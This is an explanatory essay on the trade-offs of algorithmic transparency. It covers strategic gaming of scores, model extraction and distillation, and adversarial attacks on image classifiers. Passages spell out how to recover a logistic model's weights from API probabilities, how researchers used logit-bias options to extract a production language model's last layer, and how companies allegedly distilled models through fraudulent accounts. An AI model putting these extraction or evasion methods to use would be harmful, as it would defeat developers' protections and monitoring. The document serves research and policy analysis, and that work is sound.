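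Subsidising the disadvantaged group to help it compete can make everyone except the lender worse off. Lily Hu, Nicole Immorlica and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan (2019) showed this in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, and it also happens with the same numbers used here. Say the lender begins with a cut-off of 625. A subsidy then lowers the second group's price to 0.02 per point, so the lender can raise the cut-off to 650 and stop making mistakes, but no applicant gains. A member of the subsidised group with a true score of 610 used to fake 15 points at 0.04 each, for 0.60, and must now fake 40 points at 0.02 each, for 0.80. Someone in that group at 630 used to pay nothing and now pays 0.40. In the other group, people between 575 and 599 lose their undeserved loans, and deserving people between 600 and 649 pay more than before.

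Checking people's claims is often a better remedy than raising the cut-off. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) identifies audit risk, the chance that somebody checks, as the missing lever. Suppose the lender verifies a random half of its files, and anyone caught faking loses the loan and suffers a penalty worth 1, such as a ban on reapplying. Faking then brings +1 half the time and −1 the other half, which averages zero before the cost of faking, so nobody does it. The lender can return to a public cut-off of 600 that honest people already meet. This only works for facts that documents can prove, such as income, and not for facts such as whether a family reads its books.

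### Whether hiding the rule does better

The model so far assumes that the rule is public. Hardt and colleagues doubted that a secret rule would stay secret. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) studied what happens when people know only part of a secret rule. They mention a campaign that crowdsourced data to reconstruct SCHUFA's score, which was secret at the time.

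In Ghalme and colleagues' model, the lender picks a rule that would withstand gaming if it were public, such as the cut-off of 650, and then keeps it secret. Each applicant guesses the rule from the features and results of some other people, then fakes whatever her guess requires. They define the "price of opacity" as the lender's error rate when the rule is secret minus its error rate when the same rule is public. If the difference is positive, the lender would make fewer mistakes by publishing the rule.

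A slightly wrong guess about the cut-off can do a lot of damage. Suppose everyone believes it is 640 when it is really 650. Applicants with true scores from 590 to 639 fake their way up to exactly 640, and those from 640 to 649 do nothing because they think they already qualify. The lender refuses them all, including every deserving applicant between 600 and 649. Guessing too high does less harm. If people believe the cut-off is 660, those between 610 and 649 fake more than they need to and get their loans, while those between 600 and 609 wrongly conclude that they can't qualify.

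Ghalme and colleagues call the people whose outcome depends on the wrong guess the enlargement set. They prove that openness is more accurate than secrecy whenever this set contains a larger share of applicants than twice the public rule's error rate. Secrecy reverses the decision on each person in the set, and each reversal either creates a new mistake or corrects one the public rule made. If the reversals outnumber the public rule's mistakes by more than two to one, secrecy must create more mistakes than it corrects.

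They also prove that all the reversals go in one direction, with everyone in the set approved under the public rule but refused under the secret one. Secrecy can therefore improve accuracy only by keeping out undeserving people whom the public rule would have let in. This happened in one simulation with two overlapping groups of applicants, where secrecy remained clearly more accurate however many examples people saw. A lender whose public rule lets through many cheats may therefore have good reason to keep its rule secret, while one whose public rule makes few mistakes has little to gain.

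Ghalme and colleagues estimated the size of the effect using 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an online platform where people lend to one another. They chose six features that borrowers could alter, including the amount requested and the use of bank cards. A simple rule got 84 percent of cases right when no applicants changed their features, and the gaming-resistant rule did about as well when all applicants knew it and responded. When applicants had to guess the rule from a few examples, secrecy raised the error rate by about nine percentage points. With 4,096 examples each, secrecy still raised the error rate by about four points.

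These figures come from real loan records, but the researchers calculated how each borrower would respond instead of observing it. They counted a decision as correct if it matched Prosper's own risk grade, whether or not the borrower repaid. In their main experiments, applicants aim exactly for what they believe is the cut-off. A cautious person would add a margin for error, so some of those who guessed slightly too low would still get approved. Ghalme and colleagues call the setting simplified and suggest studying more elaborate strategies.

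A more serious limit is the kind of secrecy the study examines. Its lender raises the cut-off to counter cheating and then hides it from applicants. If the secret were kept perfectly, the lender could leave the cut-off at 600. Nobody would know what to fake, every decision would be correct, and honest applicants would bear no extra burden. On the Prosper data, too, the public gaming-resistant rule only matched what an ordinary rule achieved when nobody changed their application in response. The study is therefore strong evidence against combining a raised cut-off with a half-kept secret, but little evidence against a secret that holds. Once applicants pool their results, however, the lender may be in the position that Ghalme and colleagues describe.

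The lender could also avoid the problem by predicting what applicants will guess. Ghalme and colleagues show that it could then learn a good rule despite the secrecy, but they consider it unrealistic for a lender to know applicants' guesses in advance. A lender that hides its rule from applicants also won't know how they will respond.

### When openness changes what people work on

In both models, any effort people make to raise their scores is wasted. Real applicants can also improve themselves by studying, saving or paying their debts. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) includes this possibility in a model of hiring. The hiring software uses both causal and correlational features. Causal features, such as training, make a person better at the job. Correlational features tend to accompany ability, but improving them has no effect on how well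 a person would work.

They identify a broad set of conditions under which the firm gains from disclosing its algorithm, and show that the algorithm's predictions can even become more accurate. This can happen even if the secret algorithm relied mostly on correlational features that applicants can change with almost no effort, which is when operators most fear disclosure.

An invented example with the same features shows how this is possible. Suppose 100 people apply for jobs, 50 of them able and 50 not, and a job is worth 1 unit of effort to each. The employer has noticed that able people more often fill in an optional box on the form. Forty of the able applicants fill it in, and ten of the others do. Applicants can also take a difficult course that improves their work. Completing it takes an able person 0.6 units of effort and anyone else 1.2. The employer would hire anyone who had completed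 it.

While the rule is secret, the employer hires the 50 people who filled in the box and gets 80 of its 100 decisions right. Able applicants do not know about the box, but they know that 80 percent of people like them get hired. The course could raise their chance of being hired by at most 0.2, which is not worth 0.6, so nobody takes it.

If the employer publishes the rule, everyone fills in the box and the box becomes useless. The employer must now rely on the course. Able applicants take it, because a job worth 1 justifies an effort of 0.6. The other applicants would need an effort of 1.2, which is more than the job is worth, so they skip it. All 100 decisions are now correct, and the new employees know more because they took the course.

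This improvement leaves applicants worse off. An able applicant's expected gain falls from 0.8 to 0.4, because she is now certain of a job but has to put in effort to get it. For the others, it falls from 0.2 to zero. Wang and colleagues likewise found that users are not always better off under transparency. Here disclosure benefits the operator and harms the people judged, the opposite of what its advocates usually assume.

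The example also shows when openness backfires. If the course cost everyone 0.6, all 100 would take it and the employer could no longer tell them apart. If it cost able people more than 1, nobody would take it. Either way, the employer would choose at random and get about half its decisions right, compared with 80 percent under secrecy. And if the box had been right 99 percent of the time, the employer would have gained almost no accuracy by giving it up. To rely on this result, an operator therefore needs a second feature that deserving people can acquire more easily than others can. For a lender, a long record of regular saving might qualify. A fraud detector may have nothing similar, since a fraudster can often imitate an honest customer's habits for as long as necessary.

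The model also leaves out other reasons for secrecy, such as privacy and competition, according to a summary from Carnegie Mellon University, where three of its four creators worked. In the summary, Huang says that the results extend beyond hiring to other situations in which a firm wants to learn about people's private information.

In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan (2019) asked when a designer can set a rule that makes real effort the best way to get a good score. For example, the final mark in a school course might be a weighted sum of exam and homework marks, with weights E and H. An hour of study adds one point to each mark, while an hour of copying answers adds two points to the homework mark and none to the exam mark.

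- An hour of study is worth E + H.
- An hour of copying is worth 2H.

Students who want the best mark will study if E is larger than H. Publishing the weights then helps, because students who know that the exam counts for more have a reason to study for it. But suppose that an hour of copying adds three homework points and an hour of preparing to cheat in the exam adds three exam points. One of the two will always raise the mark more than studying, whatever the weights, so the teacher has to make cheating harder, for instance by watching the exam more closely.

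Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that if any reasonable rule can get people to choose a given kind of effort, a simple weighted sum can too. This is encouraging for short additive scores like SCHUFA's, because a lender would not need a complicated secret formula to reward good conduct. The proof does not show that such a score predicts best. If homework marks predicted later success better than exam marks in past records, a learning algorithm would give homework more weight, and students who learned of this would copy their homework.

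### Who gains and who loses from gaming

The legal scholars Jane Bambauer and Tal Zarsky, in *The Algorithm Game* (2018), judged gaming by more than its effect on accuracy. They also considered fairness, efficiency and people's autonomy. According to Cofone and Strandburg, they distinguish four strategies:

- Avoidance means staying out of the system's view, as a drunk driver does who learns where the police checkpoints are.
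- Altered conduct means changing the behaviour that the system measures, as the courier does by booking early.
- Altered input means reporting false information, such as a degree one never earned.
- Obfuscation means flooding the system with false alarms, for example by sending many innocent travellers who fit the smuggler's profile.

Cofone and Strandburg think disclosure mainly increases altered conduct, and they treat avoidance as a version of it. Obfuscation is rarely possible outside law enforcement. People can lie on a form without disclosure, since they can infer from being asked a question that the answer probably counts. This seems right about which answers count but not about thresholds, because an applicant who knows that the bank asks about income still does not know how much to claim in order to qualify.

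Bambauer and Zarsky expect gaming to increase errors in most cases, but they allow for exceptions. If a system underrates certain people, gaming may help the ambitious or attentive among them to stand out and so correct the mistake. Cofone and Strandburg give a clearer example. Software that learned from biased hiring decisions may mark down applicants with certain names, and an applicant who knows this can get a fair assessment by changing her name on the form. Still, such corrections help only those who hear about the problem and are willing to act on it. Bambauer and Zarsky note that some people will refuse to game on moral or religious grounds. If changing names works, applicants who have the same names but object to changing them are still rejected, and the employer may never notice that its software needs fixing.

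Secrecy creates its own inequality. Ghalme and colleagues used Prosper's social network to simulate what individual borrowers would infer from the results of their friends and friends' friends. One borrower had contacts with a mix of outcomes, guessed the rule well and correctly left her application alone. Another would have been approved without changing anything, but nearly all her contacts had been refused. She drew the wrong lesson, changed her application and was refused because of it. A third could have reached the cut-off with reasonable effort but had too few contacts to know this. Across the simulation, when applicants had seen only a few examples, secrecy led the lender to refuse roughly half of the deserving applicants it would have approved under the public rule.

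Publishing the rule favours people who can cheaply change the features it uses, while keeping it secret favours people who have well-informed friends or can pay an adviser. These are probably often the same people, since money buys both advice and a lower card balance. Publishing removes the advantage of being better informed, but richer applicants can still change their features more easily. Secrecy preserves the information advantage and does not reliably stop richer applicants from gaming the rule, because a good adviser can tell them what to change. A lender worried about unfair gaming would do better to choose criteria that honest people of modest means can meet, and to check that applicants meet them, than to hide criteria that only the well-connected will discover.

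## Copying: what outsiders can rebuild from what they see

A rival lender wants the bank's scoring model, or one that works as well, without paying to develop it. It could obtain the weights and run the bank's own model. It could copy the model's behaviour by training a different model to give the same answers. Or it could acquire the know-how, meaning the data, methods and lessons from failed experiments, and repeat the work more cheaply.

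| What the rival copies | Disclosure that exposes it | What the rival still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Public release; for a short additive score, a functional description that includes the points; for other small models, enough black-box answers | Facts about each applicant, or the computers to run a large model |
| Behaviour | Black-box access, with some help from explanations of outputs | Money for queries, and a model of its own to train |
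| Know-how | A detailed process description, or an auditor who carries what she learned to another client | Data, computing power and time |

An operator that refuses disclosure for fear of copying should be able to say which of these it would lose.

### Solving for the weights

Black-box access to a small model can be enough to recover its weights. This is a form of model extraction, which means rebuilding all or part of a model from its answers to queries. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) studied online services that trained models on customers' data and then answered queries. Most of these services returned a probability with each yes or no, which made extraction easy.

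Take a logistic model with two inputs. It computes a weighted sum, like the bank's score, adds a constant b, and turns the result into a probability p:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂))

Anyone who sees p can undo the last step:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Each answer therefore gives one linear equation. There are three unknowns, so three well-chosen queries are enough.

| Inputs (x₁, x₂) | Returned p | ln(p / (1 − p)) | What follows |
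|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 | b = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 | b + w₁ = 2.5, so w₁ = 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 | b + w₂ = −0.5, so w₂ = −1 |

Copying a yes-or-no logistic model with d inputs takes d + 1 queries, however many records its owner trained it on. Tramèr and colleagues copied theirs with 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than ten cents on Google's service. The copier can then work out the model's answer for anybody without paying for another query.

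Now suppose the service returns only "yes" when p is above one half and "no" otherwise. At the same three points it answers yes, yes and no. From these answers the copier learns only that b and b + w₁ are positive and b + w₂ is negative, which is true of infinitely many models. The copier therefore has to find where the answer flips. With x₁ held at 0, it flips somewhere between x₂ = 0 and x₂ = 1. Each query at the midpoint halves this interval, so ten queries locate the flip at x₂ = 0.5 to within about a thousandth. A second search with x₁ held at 1 finds the flip at x₂ = 2.5, and the two points determine the line that separates yes from no.

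That takes more than twenty queries instead of three, and the copy is still incomplete, because a model with constant 1 and weights 4 and −2 would give exactly the same yes-or-no answers. A rival that only wants to approve the same people can use such a copy, but one that wants to charge riskier borrowers more needs the probabilities.

Hiding the probabilities makes copying harder but does not prevent it. Without them, Tramèr and colleagues needed up to 100 times as many queries to copy small neural networks and logistic models with several possible answers, but their copies still agreed with the originals on more than 99 percent of possible inputs.

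Decision trees, which sort each case through a series of questions, need a different attack. The confidence value returned with an answer can reveal which end point of the tree a case reached. An attacker can map the questions by changing one feature at a time and watching for a new value. On the service BigML, Tramèr and colleagues copied a tree trained on German credit data with 1,150 queries in about ten and a half minutes, and the copy matched the original on every input they tested. They had trained the original themselves in their own account.

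This kind of copying requires a service that accepts invented inputs in bulk. A lender that decides only on real applications doesn't give rivals that opportunity, so the danger is much greater for a firm that sells scores through an API.

### One layer of a production language model

Large language models have far too many weights for anyone to solve for them all in this way. But *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that outsiders could recover the last layer of some models that companies were selling at the time.

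A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token, which is a word or part of a word. To do this, it computes a list of internal numbers and multiplies the list by a large table of weights, its last layer, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. There are many more tokens than internal numbers, so the scores follow a pattern. A tiny model might have two internal numbers, p and q, and score three words as p, q and p + q. An outsider who sees enough scores will notice that the third is always the sum of the first two, and can conclude that the model computes them from only two numbers. She can't tell whether the model stores p and q themselves or, say, their sum and difference. Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer with the same kind of ambiguity.

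OpenAI's API returned only the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens, but it let customers raise the scores of chosen tokens so that the model would use them more. Carlini and colleagues used this feature to push unlikely tokens into the top five, four at a time, until they had worked out every token's score relative to the others.

With OpenAI's permission, the researchers extracted the whole last layer of two older models, ada and babbage, for under $20, confirming that the models' internal lists had 1,024 and 2,048 numbers. For two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, they recovered only the length of the list, for about $200 and $800. They estimated that extracting the whole layer of the $200 version would cost about $2,000, but did not do it, and at OpenAI's request they did not publish the lengths. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive.

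OpenAI had by then declined to publish the size or design of GPT-4, citing competition and safety. Carlini and colleagues had obtained a comparable detail about gpt-3.5-turbo for a few hundred dollars, through two minor API options that nobody had thought of as disclosure. But they saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer and no obvious way to reach the layers beneath it.

*The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) reports that researchers had still not got past that one layer by June 2026. It attributes this to limits on what an API's answers reveal about the layers underneath, not to "a missing trick". This is a good reason to doubt that outsiders will soon recover a large model's weights by this method, but it does not bear on the risk of thieves taking the file from the developer's servers.

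### Copying behaviour by distillation

Carlini and colleagues asked whether attacks like theirs add to the threat from distillation, which is training one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model (the teacher). A developer writes a large set of questions, collects the teacher's answers, discards the poor ones and trains the student to predict the rest.

In distillation, the student model has its own design and learns its own weights, so its developer doesn't need to know how many layers the teacher model has or what text it was trained on. Paying customers can therefore copy much of a model's behaviour even if the company publishes nothing about it. The method also needs less access than it once did. According to the Interconnects newsletter article *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, distillation as originally defined in 2015 trained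 the student to match the teacher's whole probability distribution, while developers today mostly use only the teacher's written answers.

Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described a small project of this kind in November 2024. According to a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), they selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to further train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They also warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

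How much a student model learns depends on its size and on the skill. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives results for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that taught several smaller ones. The tests include MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and GPQA, a set of hard science questions with four possible answers each.

| Model | Weights used per token | MATH | GPQA |
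|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student model kept most of the teacher's mathematical ability, but on the science questions it scored little better than the 25 percent expected from guessing. A developer who wants one narrow skill can therefore copy it with few resources, while broad ability is harder to copy. Epoch AI estimates, from evidence it admits is patchy, that distillation lets a developer match a rival's general ability with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less.

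### The dispute over Chinese models

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counts more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts: over 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and 150,000 by DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it said the companies used services that resell access. It also said MiniMax redirected nearly half its queries to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

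In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) extended the accusation to Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, they said that these companies and the first three had taken billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but call these campaigns the core of the companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement".

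Chinese officials had already answered a similar complaint at talks in Chengdu in July. According to AsiaOne, they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Distillation is not illegal in itself, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' outputs to build competitors.

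People disagree most about how much of Chinese models' progress comes from distillation. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason these models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, also called distillation helpful but "far from being the primary driver" of Chinese progress. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, argued that it mainly helps a model get started in a new area, and that developers then have to do much more training. Much of that is reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from trial and error.

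Lambert puts the sets of example answers that developers use at about a million prompts. By that rough measure, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges are easily enough to matter, while DeepSeek's 150,000 look more like an experiment. However, Anthropic could count only the traffic to its own models, and the agencies say that DeepSeek also drew on models from OpenAI, Google and xAI.

Some details of the agencies' account are doubtful. The agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Lambert thinks the release dates make it unlikely that Fable 5 affected that model. They also list GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, although R1 came out early that year. They may mean later versions of R1 and V3.

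Epoch AI's spending figures also count against the claim that these companies caught up mainly through distillation. MiniMax and Z.AI (also called Zhipu AI) use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs. Companies that relied mainly on answers from other companies' models would have less need to experiment. The evidence suggests that distillation gave some of these companies a real shortcut, especially in skills such as coding, but does not establish that it was the main reason they caught up.

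How the alleged copying happened matters more for decisions about disclosure. The agencies describe access through APIs, cloud providers, resellers and shared premium subscriptions. These are all ways of querying a model, and none depends on a published account of how the developer built it.

### How know-how gets out

A detailed process description could give away know-how. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that competitors could steal the design and training choices that developers disclose to outside evaluators, unless the evaluators handle this information securely.

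Much of this knowledge spreads without formal disclosure. Epoch AI says it spreads through gossip, researchers who change employers, and rivals who reconstruct a method from public hints. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first of the "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, several other developers produced their own within months, some with several times less computing power.

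A developer can't sell a new kind of model without revealing that it works. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because people try harder once they know something is possible. The developer can hide how it built the model, which may delay rivals, but they also need time to run experiments and train a model even after they have the idea. Nobody can say how much of rivals' delay after o1 was due to secrecy and how much to this work.

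### The trade-secrecy argument

Developers who want to keep designs secret usually appeal to innovation. Their argument has four premises:

1. The system took a large investment to develop.
2. Disclosure would let rivals use the results without making that investment.
3. Competition from these rivals would prevent the developer from earning its money back.
4. Developers who expect this will invest less, and the public will go without systems it would have valued.

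The conclusion also requires this loss to exceed what the public would gain from disclosure. Cofone and Strandburg reply to each step of the argument.

Trade-secret law allows rivals to reverse engineer a secret or invent the same thing independently, on the expectation that what is hard to work out was also expensive to develop. Cofone and Strandburg argue that this expectation is often wrong for systems that make decisions about people. For example, the most valuable input to a bank's credit score is its repayment records, which it already has because it lends money. The score can therefore be cheap for the bank to build and nearly impossible for anyone else to rebuild without those records.

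Whether the second premise holds depends on what is disclosed. A rival can learn from a table of error rates how well a model works, but not how to make one. A rival can learn SCHUFA's formula from its published points, but would still lack the bureau's files on individual consumers.

Cofone and Strandburg argue against the third premise by pointing out that developers can often recover their investment without secrecy. The first firm in a market may keep its customers, a service may become more useful as more people join it, and patents or copyright may block imitators. When a public agency commissions a custom system, the contract price can cover the cost of development. Cofone and Strandburg accept that the worry about recovering investment is more reasonable when an agency buys an off-the-shelf product or the developer sells in an ordinary commercial market.

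This reply is convincing for a risk score that a court system commissioned and paid for. It is weaker for a developer of large language models, whose lead may last only months, judging by o1. A patent on a training method would probably not help much against distillation, since the copier can train on the model's answers using a different method. Such a developer has a real interest in keeping its detailed recipes secret, but that is no reason to withhold test results or a general description of its safety checks.

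The fourth premise is that the market rewards good systems. Cofone and Strandburg compare decision-making systems to what economists call credence goods, whose quality buyers can't judge even after using them. If a court can't tell whether a risk score is accurate, secrecy may protect the profits of the vendor with the best salespeople. Some disclosure is then needed for investment to go into better systems.

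Openness can also increase innovation, because others can build on published work instead of repeating it. Patent law relies on this by granting inventors temporary exclusivity in return for publication. Cofone and Strandburg cite two studies in which better disclosure in patents led to more follow-on innovation, although one also found costs for the firms that disclosed. Because patent holders have legal protection, these studies can't show what would happen to a developer that published its methods without any. Cofone and Strandburg suggest staged disclosure as a compromise. For example, a developer could show its methods to a regulator now and publish them once its head start is over.

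### What secrecy about design protects once anyone can query

A developer that sells access to a model but keeps its design secret has some protection. Outsiders can't recover the deeper layers of a large model by querying it, and they have to work out the training recipe themselves. But keeping the design secret does little to stop them from copying the model's behaviour. If the model is a simple scoring model behind an API that returns probabilities, they may also be able to recover its weights in less than an afternoon.

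The defences that do address this kind of copying restrict or monitor how people query the model. Carlini and colleagues found that their attack cost ten times as much when an API did not offer log-probabilities and token bonuses together. Anthropic looks for thousands of similar prompts from coordinated accounts. Developers could also keep their strongest models for themselves or for selected customers, as Epoch AI notes, although they would give up revenue.

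These defences can harm honest scrutiny more than a published description would harm the developer. The three US agencies advise companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation. A researcher testing a chatbot for racial bias may also send thousands of nearly identical prompts, changing only the name in each. If the developer mistakes her for a distiller, her results will be based on answers it deliberately altered, and neither she nor her readers will know. A company that adopts this defence should therefore let outside testers register so that it can exempt their accounts.

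## Attack: what knowledge of a model or its defences adds

A copied model also helps anyone who wants to fool the original, because an input that fools one model often fools another. Suppose the bank uses an image model to spot forged payslips. A forger could change the colour of each pixel by too little for a clerk to notice. If the forger chooses the changes well, the model accepts the payslip. Researchers call an input altered in this way an adversarial example.

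Most of the evidence concerns image classifiers, which name what a picture shows and which researchers have publicly attacked and defended for more than a decade. Researchers usually limit how much an attack may alter the image, for example by letting each colour value change by at most 4 or 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. The most widely studied defence is adversarial training, in which developers alter the training images and train the model to classify them correctly. This makes the model less accurate on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared defended models with undefended ones of the same or a similar design and found average losses of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the test. An operator may therefore reasonably choose not to defend a model.

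### Full internals, queries or a substitute

An attacker with white-box access can use the weights to calculate which changes to an input will do the most damage. With only black-box access, the attacker has to learn from the model's answers. An attacker with neither can prepare the input on a substitute model and hope that it also fools the target. The substitute may be a public model that does the same job, or a copy of the target extracted earlier.

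*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested all three on the same defended models, using 5,000 photographs and a cap of 4 steps. The table gives the best result for each state of knowledge, measured as the share of photographs on which the attack changed the model's answer.

| What the attacker has | Older defended model (ResNet-50) | Newer defended model (Swin-L) |
|---|---|---|
| Full internals | 44% | 26% |
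| Queries only | 16% | 9% |
| An undefended substitute only | 3% | 1% |

Keeping the weights secret clearly helped these models. It helped an undefended ResNet-50 much less, since the best attack built on a substitute model still succeeded about 90 percent of the time. Secrecy about weights therefore seems useful alongside a defence but a poor replacement for one.

Knowing how a defence works can matter as much as having the weights. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested defences that compress each picture before the model sees it, which is meant to remove an attacker's alterations. Every attacker had the image model, but only some knew about the compression. With ordinary JPEG compression and a cap of 8 steps, the model still got 61 percent of pictures right against attackers unaware of the defence, but only 0.2 percent against those who knew about it and adapted. With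 a more sophisticated method, which fills in realistic detail after compressing, accuracy fell less, from 57 to 21 percent, though it fell to about 6 percent when the researchers let a fully informed attack run longer.

These figures are the best argument for hiding a defence, but they should also worry operators, because the weakest defence gained the most from secrecy. A bank that relied on hidden JPEG compression would have almost no protection once someone found out. Attackers can also discover hidden settings by trial and error. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers a defender who starts from a released model but changes which parts of each file it reads. Attacks prepared on the released model then worked much less often, but attackers who could probe the system were able to narrow down the hidden settings.

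### Whether the target has a defence at all

Whether a model is defended is about the least an operator can disclose about its security. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) tested whether even this helps an attacker. They assumed the attacker has only a substitute model, because firms guard their weights and can limit queries, and an attack developed on a substitute needs only one submission to the target.

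The study tested nine published attacks using 181 image models, 18 as substitutes and 163 as targets. Some of the models classify small pictures into ten categories (CIFAR-10), and the rest classify larger photographs into 1,000 categories (ImageNet). The table shows how often the targets were wrong, averaged over the nine attacks.

| Target | No attack | Undefended substitute | Defended substitute |
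|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 6.0% | 77.4% | 26.8% |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 12.3% | 14.8% | 21.3% |
| ImageNet, undefended | 24.2% | 57.4% | 32.4% |
| ImageNet, defended | 28.3% | 30.0% | 32.6% |

Attackers did better when their substitute model matched the target. Matching raised the error rate of undefended models by 51 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 25 on ImageNet, but raised that of defended models by only 6.5 and 2.5 points. Disclosing that a model has no defence therefore helps attackers much more than disclosing that it has one.

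Attacks differed widely in how much they gained from a substitute that matched the target. An attack called VNI-FGSM raised the error rate of defended CIFAR-10 models by 3.4 points when built on an undefended substitute and by 17.2 points when built on a defended one. On ImageNet, the increases were 1.7 and 8.1 points. Two of the weakest attacks did not benefit from matching on ImageNet. How well the substitute resisted attack made little difference, so an attacker doesn't need to know how good the target's defence is.

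Djilani and colleagues independently found the same pattern. Defended substitutes raised attack success against defended targets by about 6 points on average and lowered it by 35 points against an undefended one. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, found instead that defended substitutes did more damage to both kinds of target. Defended targets got 13 percent of pictures right when the substitute was defended and 48 percent when it was not, while undefended targets got 27 and 33 percent right. An attacker would then use a defended substitute whether or not the target was defended, and would gain nothing from an announcement of the defence. Awad and colleagues allowed changes of 16 steps, four times the cap the other two teams used on ImageNet, which may explain the disagreement.

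### A coin toss between two defences

A large matching effect does not by itself make secrecy valuable, because attackers can often guess what a sensible defender would do. A small game illustrates when guessing does not work.

Suppose the bank has two defences, A and B, for its payslip checker and can run only one at a time. A forger has to prepare for one of them.

| Forger prepares for | Bank uses A | Bank uses B |
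|---|---|---|
| A | 60% succeed | 20% succeed |
| B | 20% succeed | 60% succeed |

If the bank announces its defence, the forger prepares for it and succeeds 60 percent of the time. If the bank tosses a fair coin and hides the result, the forger is right half the time, whichever defence she prepares for:

½ × 60% + ½ × 20% = 40%

The bank can tell everyone that it tosses a coin and publish both defences in full. The forger's chance stays at 40 percent as long as she doesn't know how the coin landed. The result of the toss is much like the key in Kerckhoffs's principle, since the bank can replace it at any time by tossing again.

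How often the bank tosses the coin matters if forgers can try more than once. If it tosses once a year, a forger who prepared for A and succeeded can be 75 percent sure that the bank uses A, so her next attempt that year has a 50 percent chance of success. If she failed, B is twice as likely as A, and switching to B gives her a 47 percent chance. If the bank tosses again for every payslip, she learns nothing about the next toss from past attempts, and her chance stays at 40 percent.

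Now replace B with a defence C that is better than A against both kinds of preparation.

| Forger prepares for | Bank uses A | Bank uses C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% succeed | 10% succeed |
| C | 40% succeed | 30% succeed |

The bank should always use C. Any forger who understands the table will expect this and prepare for C, so she succeeds 30 percent of the time whether or not the bank announces its choice. Choosing by coin toss instead would raise her chance to 35 percent.

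Fenaux and colleagues used their measurements to set up games of this kind, in which the defender chooses between a defended and an undefended model and the attacker chooses a substitute. In the simultaneous game, neither side sees the other's choice. In the leader-follower game, the defender announces its choice and the attacker responds. They use the difference between the two outcomes to measure how much transparency hurts the defender.

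For VNI-FGSM, the error rates were:

| Attacker's substitute | CIFAR-10, undefended target | CIFAR-10, defended target | ImageNet, undefended target | ImageNet, defended target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 85.55% | 15.68% | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 29.82% | 29.47% | 34.84% | 36.41% |

CIFAR-10 is a real example of the game with C. The defended model does better against either substitute, though only slightly in the second row, so the attacker gets 29.47 percent with or without an announcement.

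On ImageNet, neither the defended nor the undefended model is always better. A defender who announces the defended model has an error rate of 36.41 percent. By secretly using the undefended model about 22 percent of the time, the defender can limit the error rate to 36.07 percent, whichever substitute the attacker uses. Transparency therefore raises the error rate by 0.34 percentage points.

Across all the attacks, announcing the choice made the defender worse off in 11 of 18 cases, by between 0.02 and 1.04 points. Real attackers can also choose which attack to use. When Fenaux and colleagues allowed this, announcing the choice did not hurt the defender on CIFAR-10 and left it 0.18 points worse off on ImageNet, or about nine pictures in a test of 5,000.

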